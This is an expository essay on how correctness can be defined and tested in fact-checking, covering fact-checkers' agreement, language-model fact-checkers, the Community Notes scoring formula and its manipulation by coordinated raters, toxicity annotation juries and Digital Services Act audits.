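Researchers who want a label for each claim usually borrow the verdicts of professional fact-checkers. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of how logic and software verification could support fact-checking, divide the professionals' work into nine stages:

1. Monitor what public figures and social media users are saying.
2. Select the claims worth checking.
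3. Match each claim against earlier fact-checks.
4. Construct a precise version of the claim that evidence can settle.
5. Gather the evidence.
6. Adjudicate, which means reaching a verdict.
7. Justify the verdict to readers.
8. Correct the verdict if new evidence overturns it.
9. Intervene to limit the harm the claim does.

Kekatos and colleagues found no formal definition of correctness for four of these stages (matching, constructing, justifying and correcting). Software already matches claims and writes justifications, but without a stated test of whether the result is right. Existing systems mostly leave out constructing and correcting.

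Matching requires a rule for when two sentences make the same claim. *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* (2023) compared the American fact-checking sites Snopes and PolitiFact, using software to pair their articles. The software paired a claim that five people died in the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021, with a claim that only one person died that day. Snopes rated the first True and PolitiFact rated the second False, so the two sites seemed to disagree when they didn't. People find matching difficult too. In *Assisting the Human Fact-Checkers* (2021), three annotators judged whether an earlier fact-check could settle a new sentence. Their agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

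Kekatos and colleagues propose that a checker's published justification should follow logically from the evidence the checker actually used. Human fact-checkers might not always pass this test. Several of those interviewed for *Show Me the Work* (2025) struggled to say how they reach a verdict, and one mentioned instinct, although when pressed they pointed to the evidence. Passing the test would not be enough either, because, as Kekatos and colleagues accept in response to an objection, a logically sound argument can still mislead, for example by citing a crime figure that is true but outdated.

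Correcting old fact-checks becomes a problem when, for example, a statistics office revises a figure that dozens of them cite, and someone has to work out which verdicts must change. Since the 1980s, logicians have studied how to revise a set of beliefs when new information contradicts it, but Kekatos and colleagues found nobody applying this work to published fact-checks.

They found the same pattern across the field. Of the 121 works they classified, 30 apply formal methods directly to fact-checking and related problems, 57 describe methods fact-checking could borrow from other fields, and 34 provide context, such as laws and standards. These counts are approximate, because the researchers found works by following citations and didn't measure how consistently they had sorted them. Still, the ratio suggests that a shortage of mathematical tools is not the main obstacle. Someone has to state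 a claim precisely before the tools can work on it.

### One sentence, several claims

Kekatos and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "Unemployment fell by 10% in Cyprus during 2025." Before checking it, someone has to decide which people it covers, which dates to compare, which measure of unemployment to use and which edition of the data, since statistics offices revise their figures. The researchers' version covers the registered labour force from January 1 to December 31 and uses the seasonally adjusted rate from a fixed edition of data from Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office.

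"10%" is also ambiguous. It could mean a tenth of the earlier figure or ten percentage points. The figures in this table are invented, and each row shows one possible reading of the sentence.

| Reading | Before | After | Change | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate, January to December, first edition | 5.0% | 4.5% | 10% lower | True |
| The same figures, with "10%" meaning points | 5.0% | 4.5% | 0.5 points lower | False |
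| The same months, revised edition | 5.0% | 4.7% | 6% lower | False |
| Average for 2024 and average for 2025 | 5.4% | 5.1% | 6% lower | False |
| Rate for people under 25, January to December | 15.0% | 15.3% | 2% higher | False |
| Number of people registered as unemployed | 12,000 | 10,800 | 10% lower | True |

A rate of 5% can't fall by ten percentage points, so a sensible checker would assume the speaker meant a tenth. But if a country's rate fell from 25% to 15%, the speaker probably meant points, and a checker who insisted on a tenth would wrongly call the sentence false. The choice between the first and third rows is harder. The speaker may have correctly quoted the latest figures in January, before a revision in March made the sentence false. A fair checker might rate the speaker honest and the sentence wrong, which can't be done with a single label.

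Once someone has chosen a row, a computer can do the arithmetic and prove the verdict. Kekatos and colleagues say this step is possible today, but that there is no formal method for choosing the row. The proof covers only the version of the claim that the computer received. If software interprets "10%" as percentage points without telling the user, it will produce a valid proof that the sentence is false. This is worse than an unsupported guess because people are more likely to trust a proof.

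### How far fact-checkers agree

If different organisations often chose different readings, their verdicts would conflict. *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* found 749 claims checked by Snopes between 2016 and August 2022 that seemed to match a claim checked by PolitiFact. The two sites gave 521 of them (70%) the same rating. The researchers then read the other 228 pairs to find out why the ratings differed.

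| Reason for the difference | Claims |
|---|---|
| The sites use different rating scales | 98 |
| They focused on different aspects of the claim | 59 |
| The claims were similar but not the same | 57 |
| Snopes could not settle a claim that PolitiFact rated | 13 |
| The verdicts conflict | 1 |

The one conflict concerned how to read a 2014 column by Ben Carson, later a presidential candidate, which stated that "anyone" involved in voter fraud should be deported and lose their citizenship. Snopes took "anyone" to mean immigrants and chose Mostly True, while PolitiFact thought it could include any American and chose Mostly False.

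The sites conflicted on only one of 749 pairs, but that count treats differences of focus as agreement. Snopes and PolitiFact differed slightly in judgement on a claim that members of Congress had given themselves a 21% pay raise. Snopes rated it False, while PolitiFact rated it Mostly False because lawmakers' office budgets had risen. If we exclude only the 57 pairs that weren't really the same claim, the sites gave identical ratings 75% of the time.

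Other comparisons give similar results. *FACTors* (Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues, 2025) cites one earlier study in which PolitiFact and *The Washington Post* agreed on 49 of 77 fact-checks, and another in which Brazilian organisations agreed on 97 of 142 during the 2022 election. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) compared PolitiFact's and the *Post*'s ratings of statements Donald Trump made as president, and found a correlation of only 0.45. When Trump exaggerated his environmental awards, for example, the *Post* gave him its worst ordinary rating and PolitiFact chose Half True. The *Post* has since dropped its Fact Checker column (Duke Reporters' Lab, 2026).

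Markowitz and colleagues found nearly complete agreement on the simpler question of whether a statement was false. The *Post*'s database contained only statements the newspaper had already judged false or misleading, which weakens this evidence. However, when the researchers searched the database for the 64 statements that PolitiFact had rated True or Mostly True, they found only one.

Fact-checkers also choose claims that look suspicious, which makes them more likely to agree. *Fact-check?* (2026) reports that only 8% of professional fact-checkers' verdicts are "true" in the collection that Altuncu and colleagues assembled from 39 organisations. Two checkers who each rated 90% of claims false at random would agree 82% of the time. Altuncu and colleagues also found that only 2.6% of the 113,762 distinct claims in their collection had been checked by more than one organisation, so most verdicts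 cannot be compared with another organisation's.

Agreement is lower on claims that nobody selected for being suspicious. In *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), specialists with fact-checking experience judged statements taken from AI models' answers about the news. Their agreement was 0.39, again on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They disagreed mostly about how strictly to apply the standard. One statement was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem, and experts who knew the same facts could still disagree about whether "most" was accurate.

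Professional fact-checkers' verdicts are therefore a good test oracle for blatant falsehoods but a poor one for exaggerations and loose wording. A detector that disagrees with a fact-checker about a fabricated quotation is almost certainly wrong. If the detector rates a claim False and PolitiFact rates it Half True, PolitiFact's label alone can't show which is wrong.

### Language models as fact-checkers

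*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 300 real claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of professional fact-checks with evidence attached. The models received the evidence for each claim mixed with passages written for other claims, and had to label the claim "supported", "refuted", "not enough information" or "conflicting evidence".

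A small open model, Qwen 3.5 9B, got 186 claims right. A version three times as large got 156 right, mainly because it answered "not enough information" more often, on 151 claims compared with 93. When the larger model chose "supported", "refuted" or "conflicting", it was right 81% of the time, compared with 75% for the small one. The small model is therefore better for getting as many correct verdicts as possible, but the larger one suits anyone who would rather have no verdict than a wrong one.

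The researchers also gave the small model the same evidence passages in five different orders. The order does not affect whether a claim is true, so the verdict should not change, but it stayed the same for only 200 of the 300 claims. This is a metamorphic test like those used on search engines.

In another test, Pavlíček and colleagues removed the relevant evidence and left only passages about other claims. The systems still reached a verdict on 7% to 14% of claims. Some of these verdicts may have been correct, because a model can draw on a fact from its training data or find a useful passage by luck, but a reader who checked the citations would usually find no support for the verdict.

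These models were fairly small and ran with their reasoning switched off, so stronger systems would probably do better. For *NewsBench*, Wilde and colleagues built a judge from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 and let it search the web. Its macro F1 score, a version of F1 that gives true and false claims equal weight, was 0.69 out of 1. By the experts' labels, the judge called too many claims false. But a senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 claims that the judge had called false and the experts had called true, and found that 60% were either wrong or open to real doubt. In one, an AI model had written that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. A better judge could therefore lose points for noticing errors that the experts missed.

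Agreement among several models isn't enough to verify a claim, because they can all make the same mistake, just as independently written programs can share a fault. In *JuryProbe* (2026), a panel of three models unanimously accepted that the film *Pacific Rim* came out on July 14, 2013. All three rejected the claim when given a reference with the correct date, July 12.

### When the evidence is silent

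Often a search finds nothing that either confirms or contradicts a claim. Imagine a rumour that a mayor secretly owns a casino. There are plenty of articles about the mayor and the casino, but none mentions who owns it. Three recent systems have different rules for such a case:

- *LLMpedia* (2026), which checks encyclopedia articles written by a language model, requires the verdict "insufficient". Its instructions allow "refuted" only if the evidence contains a statement that contradicts the claim.
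- *ClaimCheck* (2025), a fact-checking system for small models, instructs the model to answer "Refuted" if no credible source supports the claim.
- *NewsBench* has only two labels. It reserves "false" for clear contradictions, so by its rule the rumour counts as "true".

The evidence is identical in all three cases, and each system would be following its instructions. *ClaimCheck*'s instructions are also inconsistent, because another line reserves "Not Enough Evidence" for claims where a thorough search finds nothing relevant. If a search found nothing about the mayor, either answer would fit the instructions.

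People who invent a story rarely leave documents that contradict it, so a checker who rates claims false only when evidence contradicts them will miss many invented stories. But a true story can also lack a second source for its first few hours, and a checker who treats a lack of confirmation as disproof will call it false. Each rule suits some purposes, and professional fact-checkers also have to choose between them. In April 2021, Snopes rated as Unproven a claim that the rapper DMX had received a COVID-19 vaccine days before his heart attack. Three days later, PolitiFact rated it False.

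In some fields, checkers often find no evidence for or against a claim. In *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), five experts each checked the same five medical claims against research abstracts. In 20 of the 25 judgements, the expert found none of the abstracts relevant. A system that labelled the claim "refuted" in all of these cases would give medical advice that no study supports.

Kekatos and colleagues list the confusion of "refuted" with "unsupported" as an open problem in the field and recommend a formal treatment that distinguishes the two. This would make verdicts clearer, but a platform deciding what to do with unsupported posts would still have to weigh the risk of flagging true stories against the risk of missing hoaxes.

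### Sound reasoning and lucky labels

The standard benchmarks for automated fact-checking include the correct label for each claim but not a correct line of reasoning. Kekatos and colleagues point out that a system that derives its verdict from the evidence therefore scores the same as one that happens to pick the right label. If the benchmark labels the Cyprus sentence "true", a system that looks up both unemployment rates and calculates the fall gets full marks, but so does one that answers "true" because the sentence sounds like an official press release.

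In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) found something close to this in practice when they tested nine systems on four collections of claims. On the collection of climate claims from social media, the most accurate system was a model called Longformer, at 62%. It was given only the claims, without evidence, so it must have relied on patterns in their wording. It beat the two systems that had come first and second in a 2025 fact-checking competition, both of which retrieve evidence. One of those two had the best macro F1 on a collection of scientific claims, 0.70, but scored only 0.31 on the climate claims.

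Many of the errors that claim-checking systems make come from poor evidence. When Usmanova and colleagues replaced the passages the systems had retrieved with ones human annotators had chosen, accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points. An accuracy score for the whole system doesn't show whether an error came from the search or from the reasoning.

Some systems make their reasoning checkable. Kekatos and colleagues describe VeriFin, which translates financial claims into formulas and tests them against companies' filed accounts. It accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the comparison methods accepted between 6 and 92. Ordinary news is harder to put into formulas. Pavlíček and colleagues tried a looser safeguard, in which models quote evidence for and against a claim and a program checks that the quotations are real. Another model audits what the quotations establish, and fixed rules determine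 the verdict. Between 77% and 81% of the verdicts were correct, little better than the 75% the small model achieved on its own. A real quotation can still fail to support the conclusion, but a reader can see which quotation to dispute.

### A code that regulates procedure

Fact-checkers have a written standard, the International Fact-Checking Network's code of principles. Organisations that sign it must pass a yearly assessment, according to *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023). The code has five commitments: nonpartisanship and fairness, transparency about sources, transparency about funding and organisation, transparency about methods, and an open corrections policy. None of the five defines a correct verdict. Kekatos and colleagues classify all but the funding commitment as rules for how fact-checkers work.

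Kekatos and colleagues regard such a code as "structurally, a specification", because an assessor can check whether an organisation follows it. The clearest example is the rule that fact-checkers must describe their sources "in enough detail that readers can replicate" the check. An assessor can follow the sources in a published article and see whether they lead to the figures it cites. The rule therefore partly specifies the article, but not the verdict.

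Two organisations could comply fully with the code and still publish different verdicts on the Cyprus sentence, True if they used the first edition of the data and False if they used the revised edition. The code requires each article to identify its data, so readers can find out why the verdicts differ, which they can't do from a hoax detector's label alone.

The code also lets organisations reach verdicts in different ways. At one of three well-known organisations described in *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), editors decide the rating by majority vote. A Polish fact-checker interviewed for *Show Me the Work* said everyone on the team has to agree before an article appears. Crowd-written notes on X need agreement between raters who usually disagree. If two of three editors think a claim is false, the first rule produces a verdict and the second produces no article. An auditor could confirm that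 each organisation always followed its own rule, a form of procedural regularity, without learning whether the claims were false.

Nonpartisanship is harder to audit than sourcing because it also depends on which claims an organisation chooses to check. Markowitz and colleagues searched the *Post*'s much larger database for 513 Trump statements that PolitiFact had rated Half True or worse, and could not find 23% of them. An assessor can ask whether an organisation applies its published selection criteria equally to all parties. But criteria such as whether a claim is significant, or would make a typical person wonder if it is true, leave a lot to the editor's judgment. Even a scrupulous organisation's tally of false verdicts can't show which politician lies most, because the claims it checks aren't a random sample.

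Automated systems could follow similar rules. A developer could require its detector to record exactly how it interpreted each claim, which edition of any data it used and which passages decided the verdict. Kekatos and colleagues also describe a rule that a human must review every flagged item within 30 minutes during a crisis. Software can continuously monitor whether a platform meets that deadline, but this would not detect a reviewer who misread a post.

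## Community Notes: agreement between opposed raters as the test

Community Notes is the system X uses to attach corrections and context to misleading posts. Volunteers write notes and rate each other's notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note publicly if "enough contributors from different points of view" rate it helpful, and the system has no definition of "misleading" for anyone to apply.

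Community Notes began in January 2021 as Birdwatch and at first used majority rule. It switched to bridging in March 2022 (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026, *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*). Its designers, Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), wanted to select notes that were "objectively informative and subjectively helpful". Ratings measure helpfulness directly, but they measure whether a note is objectively informative only if people who usually disagree seldom agree on something false.

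### How the score works

The core of the system is a formula that predicts how each person will rate each note, counting helpful as 1, somewhat helpful as 0.5 and not helpful as 0. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, a paper by researchers at Stanford and X, give it as:

predicted rating = constant + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The constant is the general level of ratings, and the rater term is positive for people who rate generously. The two viewpoints are numbers that the software learns from the ratings, so raters don't have to declare their politics. People who usually rate notes alike get similar viewpoints, while people who usually disagree tend to get viewpoints with opposite signs. On X, these numbers typically match political orientation. The note term is the support that viewpoints can't explain, and it is the note's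 score.

The software chooses all these numbers together so that its predictions match the real ratings as closely as possible while the numbers stay small. Laprevotte (2026) writes in *Needs More Ratings* that the penalty for a large note term is five times the penalty for a large viewpoint. So if one side's loyalty could explain a note's support, the software attributes most of the support to that loyalty. X recalculates everything hourly, for about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters.

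As of November 2026, a note needs a term of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5 to be published. It also needs at least four helpful ratings from each side of the scale, and sometimes more. A second model, added in late 2025, can publish notes with fewer ratings after the core model has assessed them. A note can be published or withdrawn until its status locks two weeks after it was written.

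Suppose the constant is 0.2, all the rater terms are 0, and every rater has a viewpoint of +1 or −1. Note P has a term of 0.10 and a viewpoint of 0.6. Note Q has a term of 0.42 and a viewpoint of 0.05.

| | Note P | Note Q |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted rating from the +1 side | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Predicted rating from the −1 side | −0.30 | 0.57 |
| Average if 90% of raters are on the +1 side | 0.78 | 0.66 |
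| Average if each side counts equally | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| Note term | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Shown? | No | Yes |

The formula has no lower limit, so a prediction of −0.30 means firm rejection. P has the higher average among its raters, but only Q is shown. In this example, the note term is the average with each side counted equally, minus the constant, so recruiting more raters on the +1 side would raise P's overall average but not its score.

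### When another helpful rating hides a note

The penalty on note terms also makes the threshold a test of how many people have rated the note. Laprevotte calculates that it works like starting every note with about nine extra ratings that contribute nothing to its score. If n people rate a note, its term is roughly

note term = average amount by which ratings beat expectations × n / (n + 8.97)

Suppose nine people with rater terms of 0 all rate a note helpful, and viewpoints have no effect. Each rating is 0.8 above the expected 0.2, so the note term is 0.8 × 9 / 17.97 = 0.401, which is just enough to meet the threshold.

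Now a tenth person, who is so generous that their expected rating is 0.7, also rates the note helpful. This rating is only 0.3 higher than expected. If the other numbers stay fixed, the note term becomes 7.5 / 18.97 = 0.395 and the note falls below the threshold, although all ten people rated it helpful.

The Community Notes formula violates the sensible metamorphic relation that another "helpful" rating should never hide a note. Selvam and colleagues found that a "not helpful" rating can also raise a note's score.

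Laprevotte proposes a rule based on precedent. Subject to some further safeguards, a note would appear if the evidence for it were at least as strong as the evidence for five notes that X had already published, on each of eight measures such as support and opposition from each side. Another supporting rating could never disqualify a note if the earlier notes and the estimates about raters stayed fixed. In a test on 857,256 notes, 35,945 that X did not publish would have appeared under the rule.

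X sometimes asks randomly chosen contributors to rate a note, rather than relying on people who sought it out. These ratings were favourable 85.8% of the time for the rule's additional notes and 86.5% of the time for the notes that only X published. The rule would inherit any bias in X's earlier decisions, and Laprevotte found that coordinated accounts could also promote a note more easily under it.

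### Accuracy, coverage and delay

The notes that X shows seem to be accurate, at least on COVID-19 and vaccines. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 97% of the notes examined on these topics were entirely accurate.

Most notes never appear. Of the 1.85 million notes written by January 2025, 7.9% had the status "helpful", 4.0% were "not helpful" and 88.1% still needed more ratings. Laprevotte puts the published share at 9% and cites a finding that 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never show any.

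Some of those notes were surely wrong or unnecessary, and without a definition of "misleading" nobody can count how many should have appeared. But a lack of ratings explains part of the backlog. Laprevotte identified 529,847 notes that failed the core model only because their term was under 0.40. About a third would pass if they kept receiving similar ratings, but many never will because ratings often stop within a few days.

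Notes also arrive late, on average 26 hours after the post. Miller and colleagues cite one study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared and another that estimated a 62% reduction in spread. These large reductions apply only to sharing after the note appears, and earlier research found that about 80% of a post's engagement had already happened by then. If a note cuts the remaining 20% by 46%, the total falls by only about 9%. This helps explain why, as Laprevotte reports, the introduction of Community Notes did little to reduce overall engagement with misinformation.

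Coverage is probably worst where the two sides disagree most. Before the November 2026 US midterm elections, the ratings company NewsGuard collected posts on X that made false claims about the vote. Only 13 had notes, and 93.1% of the false claims went unflagged, according to eNCA's *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). NewsGuard chose the posts, so the figure doesn't apply to false posts in general.

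Selvam and colleagues estimated that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could push up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores over the threshold. They tested only the core formula. X has other safeguards, including one it added because of this research. That safeguard compares a note's score with its score among raters X asked for an opinion.

People can also organise to hide a note. In Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes*, the Tow Center describes a note that corrected a baseless story about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine. The note earned "helpful" status in about three hours. The account behind the story then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later the note lost its status. The timing doesn't prove that the appeal caused the change, but the Tow Center found at least twenty similar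 appeals by that channel and another.

### Meta replaces its American fact-checkers

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would stop using outside fact-checkers in the United States and introduce community notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said fact-checking had led to "too much censorship", which professional fact-checkers strongly dispute. According to Meta's *Community Notes* page, people who disagreed in past ratings must agree that a note is helpful, which is much the same rule as X's. Meta started from X's published algorithm, but Laprevotte describes Meta's current version as closed-source. Outsiders can download X's code and ratings and recalculate the scores, but they can't do this for Meta's notes.

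In September 2026 Meta said its system had more than 1.4 million contributors and had produced over 50,000 notes, and that more than 200 million Americans saw one in July. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, points out that this is only 0.036 published notes per contributor. Meta's figures don't show what share of misleading posts got a note. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, gives a rough estimate for Instagram, where notes covered 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked. The sample is narrow, but coverage of false posts is a closer measure of the system's goal than the number of contributors.

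Meta published its figures as it began testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America, where it still pays fact-checkers but may eventually replace them. Its Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation, called notes an insufficient replacement and urged Meta to keep both, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). Using both seems sensible because a fact-checker can publish a correction that half the public rejects, and a note can persuade people who would ignore a fact-checker.

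### Notes written by AI

X has let outside developers submit AI-written notes since September 2025. The largest AI writer is X's own, built on its sister company's Grok models. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those shown, though its notes received only 22% of the ratings. By September, X was showing 86% more notes each day than when it introduced AI writers.

Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, stress that people still decide which notes appear. This is an important safeguard, but raters can only choose among the notes they receive. On 42% of the posts where a note was shown, no person had proposed a note. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that contributors were satisfied with the AI's note, but some may not have had time to write another.

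The AI writer also learns from the ratings. X trained one of its models on what people had found helpful, and another model discards drafts that raters seem unlikely to approve. If a persuasive mistake gets as many helpful ratings as a correct explanation, this training won't teach the writer to avoid it. X also has software that compares a note's sources with the images in the post, which should catch some errors. But the paper's main results measure how many notes appeared, how quickly they appeared and how many ratings they took, all of which use the raters' verdict as the standard.

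Another part of the system predicts which posts will end up showing a note and skips most of the rest. It keeps 17% of the posts in the largest feed of candidates. This saves volunteers' time, but it probably also reduces attempts to correct false posts on divisive subjects, because notes on those subjects rarely pass.

### True notes that fail and false notes that pass

The example of notes P and Q would be the same if P were true and Q were false. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes a real case like P. During the count in the Los Angeles mayoral election, an influencer took screenshots of the Associated Press's changing vote totals and presented them as evidence of fraud against the candidate Spencer Pratt. The Associated Press, the state's governor and law enforcement all disputed the claim, and fact-checkers quickly covered it. People and AI systems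 both submitted notes, but none got enough agreement to appear.

The designers reply that agreement across the divide is the purpose of the system. In Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes*, Keith Coleman, who leads the project, says the team wanted notes found helpful "even by people who normally disagree", and that COVID-19 was a good test. A correction that one side rejects may not change many minds on that side, and a stream of them could make that side distrust the system. DiResta accepts part of this argument, since a correction from other users can have legitimacy with people who distrust institutions. X also doesn't declare a post accurate when its notes fail to win agreement from both sides; the notes keep the status "needs more ratings".

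This is a good reason not to present P as the community's shared view. It helps an undecided reader less, because they see the disputed post with no note, as if nobody had questioned it. Requiring agreement also gives each side a veto, so supporters of a false claim can keep a correction hidden by rating it unhelpful, however strong its sources are.

The opposite failure occurs when both sides share a mistake. Suppose a post correctly says that the Great Wall of China is not visible from the Moon, and someone adds a note claiming that it is. If people on both sides believe the myth and give the note an average rating of 0.9, that average is 0.7 above the constant, and with enough ratings the note passes easily. Contributors can mark a note as inaccurate, but only if they recognise the error.

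The formula has only one viewpoint scale, so it can't require agreement between, say, astronomers and everyone else if both groups are politically mixed. X could add more scales, but Selvam and colleagues warn that the software might then look for agreement between people who differ over tone or humour. The 97% accuracy figure suggests that shared mistakes are uncommon in notes about vaccines, but vaccines are heavily researched, and the figure may not hold for subjects few raters know about.

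### Whose labels count in toxicity detection

Developers of software that detects abusive comments also depend on annotators who disagree with each other. They usually ask several of them whether a comment is toxic, treat the majority answer as correct and measure how often the software matches it. This can make the software look much better than its users find it.

Suppose annotators are unanimous on half of a set of comments and split 60–40 on the other half. A detector that always matches the majority scores 100% when graded against the majority's answers. But it agrees with individual annotators only 80% of the time, and no detector that gives one answer per comment could do better.

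Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) measured this effect in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*. Some disagreement is carelessness, so they first estimated how often annotators would contradict themselves if asked again. They removed those inconsistencies and compared the software's output with each person's stable opinion. On one toxicity task, this lowered the software's score from 0.95 to 0.73. The score is the probability that the software rates a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, so guessing would get 0.5.

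*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) then proposed letting developers choose whose opinions count. A model learns to predict how each annotator would rate any comment. The developer specifies the make-up of a jury, the software selects annotators who fit, and their predicted ratings decide the outcome. In a trial, the juries that practitioners chose changed 14% of classifications.

Suppose 70% of women and 20% of men would call a comment toxic. In a pool of annotators that is three-quarters men, only 32.5% would call it toxic, so the majority label would be "not toxic". In a jury of eight women and four men, the average would be 53%, so the label would be "toxic". A bridging rule that required support from both groups would not label the comment toxic. If the comment insults women, that rule would give men a veto over whether it counts as abuse. The case for bridging is stronger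 when each side might unfairly accuse the other than when one group bears most of the harm.

Jury learning makes the choice of judges explicit, and an auditor can check that the software followed it, but somebody still has to justify a jury with eight women rather than six. A juror's demographic group may also reveal little about that person's opinions. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) found that adding information about demographic groups to models of individual annotators didn't significantly improve their predictions of toxicity ratings.

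Language models could supply simulated jurors cheaply, but Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreements?* that the models they tested were poor at predicting where people would disagree. Reasoning training made these predictions worse, though it generally improved the models' other results. The personas tried in search evaluation also didn't reliably reproduce human views. A developer who wants a jury of simulated women would still need ratings from real women to check whether the simulation resembles them.

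## Audits and liability when the law defines no correct ranking

A feed's operator can choose whose opinions count, but a regulator still has to decide whether the operator has behaved acceptably. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) addresses this without defining a correct ranking. It requires large platforms to explain how they rank content, study the harm their systems might do and pay an independent auditor to check their compliance every year.

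The strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. The European Commission enforces these duties and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, as Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act*. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to the services covered.

### Which duties have a yes-or-no answer

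Most of the duties have one part that anyone with the right access can check and another that depends on a standard the law does not define.

| Duty | Yes-or-no question | What the law leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the main ranking parameters | Is there a description, and does it match the code? | Which parameters are "main", and what counts as plain language |
| Offer a feed not based on profiling | Does the option exist? | What counts as profiling, and how easy the option must be to find and keep |
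| Keep a public archive of ads | Does every ad have an entry with the required details? | Very little |
| Give researchers access to public data | Can a qualified researcher get the data? | How soon and in what form |
| Assess systemic risks every year | Did the company write an assessment and keep the documents behind it? | How thorough it must be, and which risks matter most |
| Reduce those risks | Is there a measure for each risk? | Which measures are "reasonable, proportionate and effective" |

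*Systemic risks* include the spread of illegal content and harm to human rights, elections, public health and mental wellbeing. A change to a feed can reduce one of these risks and increase another. Suppose a new ranking model shows users 10% fewer threats but hides some legitimate political posts. The company has to consider both effects, but the Act does not specify how many hidden posts are acceptable for a given reduction in threats.

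Auditors' opinions reflect this difference. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers the 2025 reports on 23 services. 87% of services received a fully positive opinion on the duty to keep the documents behind a risk assessment, but only 32% received one on the duty to identify and assess the risks, and 30% on the duty to reduce them.

### One duty, from the law to the opinion

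The accounting firm EY audited Facebook in 2024. One duty it examined requires services that offer several ways of ranking posts to let users choose one and change their choice at any time, using a control that is directly and easily accessible.

EY first needed *audit criteria*, which the European Commission's rules define as the standards an auditor uses to assess compliance with each duty. For these, according to Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, EY copied the text of the law and added Meta's own definitions where Meta had any. EY's contract ruled out opinions on legal interpretation, and its report left Meta to define ambiguous terms.

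EY then inspected Facebook and confirmed that the control was there, worked at any time and was easy for users to reach. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond the Checkbox* that EY reached a positive conclusion and used nearly identical wording in its report on Instagram.

Campaigners had noticed that Facebook's feed without profiling was "non-sticky", meaning that Facebook did not keep the user's choice. This test missed the problem because EY had no criterion for how long a choice must last, so a control that users had to set repeatedly could still pass. Holznagel thinks the law requires an effective choice between algorithms and notes that EY's report did not mention the issue.

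Other auditors tested the same duty differently. EY compared YouTube's recommendations before and after changing the options and concluded that the options influenced the ranking, though it didn't report by how much. YouTube passed. KPMG could not get enough evidence about all the changes TikTok had made to its recommender during the year, so it could not confirm that the options had worked throughout, and TikTok did not pass. Solarova and colleagues observe that auditors gave negative conclusions where they admitted the limits of their evidence, while less well-supported claims passed. TikTok's result may therefore be due more to KPMG's caution than to the quality of TikTok's controls.

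An auditor could run a stricter test without defining the correct feed. The auditor would create two accounts with the same location, language and followed accounts, give them very different viewing histories, and switch both to the feed without profiling. The two feeds should match, apart from differences that also appear between identical accounts. This is a metamorphic relation of the kind testers use on search engines. If one account has watched football for a week and still gets more football than the other, the platform would need to explain the difference.

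Solarova and colleagues recommend similar audits, which simulate users and record what the algorithm shows them. They cite a study in which TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented. An auditor can tell that this explanation is false without knowing which videos TikTok should have shown.

### How often auditors object

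*Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) tabulates the first round of audits, which covered 19 services. Of the 1,305 results for duties that applied to the service being audited, auditors found compliance in 81%, partial compliance in 7% and non-compliance in 3%. They reached no conclusion in 8%, about half of them because the Commission was already investigating and the rest for lack of evidence.

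KPMG reports that 11% of opinions in that round were negative, compared with 6% in 2025. The 11% figure matches Zornetta's table if one counts partial compliance as negative and excludes cases without a conclusion.

Auditors give negative opinions most often where failures are easy to see. In 2025, 43% of services received one for the duty to tell people promptly what happened to their reports of illegal content and how to appeal. None received one for the duties on recommender systems, compared with 13% to 25% the year before, depending on the duty. Auditors can count late notifications, but the law gives them no correct order of posts to check a feed against. The lack of negative opinions on recommender systems is therefore weak evidence that the feeds are good.

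Numbers help auditors in other areas too. Zalando, an online fashion shop, had to publish statistics about its content moderation. Its auditors applied the company's own methods to its internal data, got different figures and concluded that the published ones were wrong.

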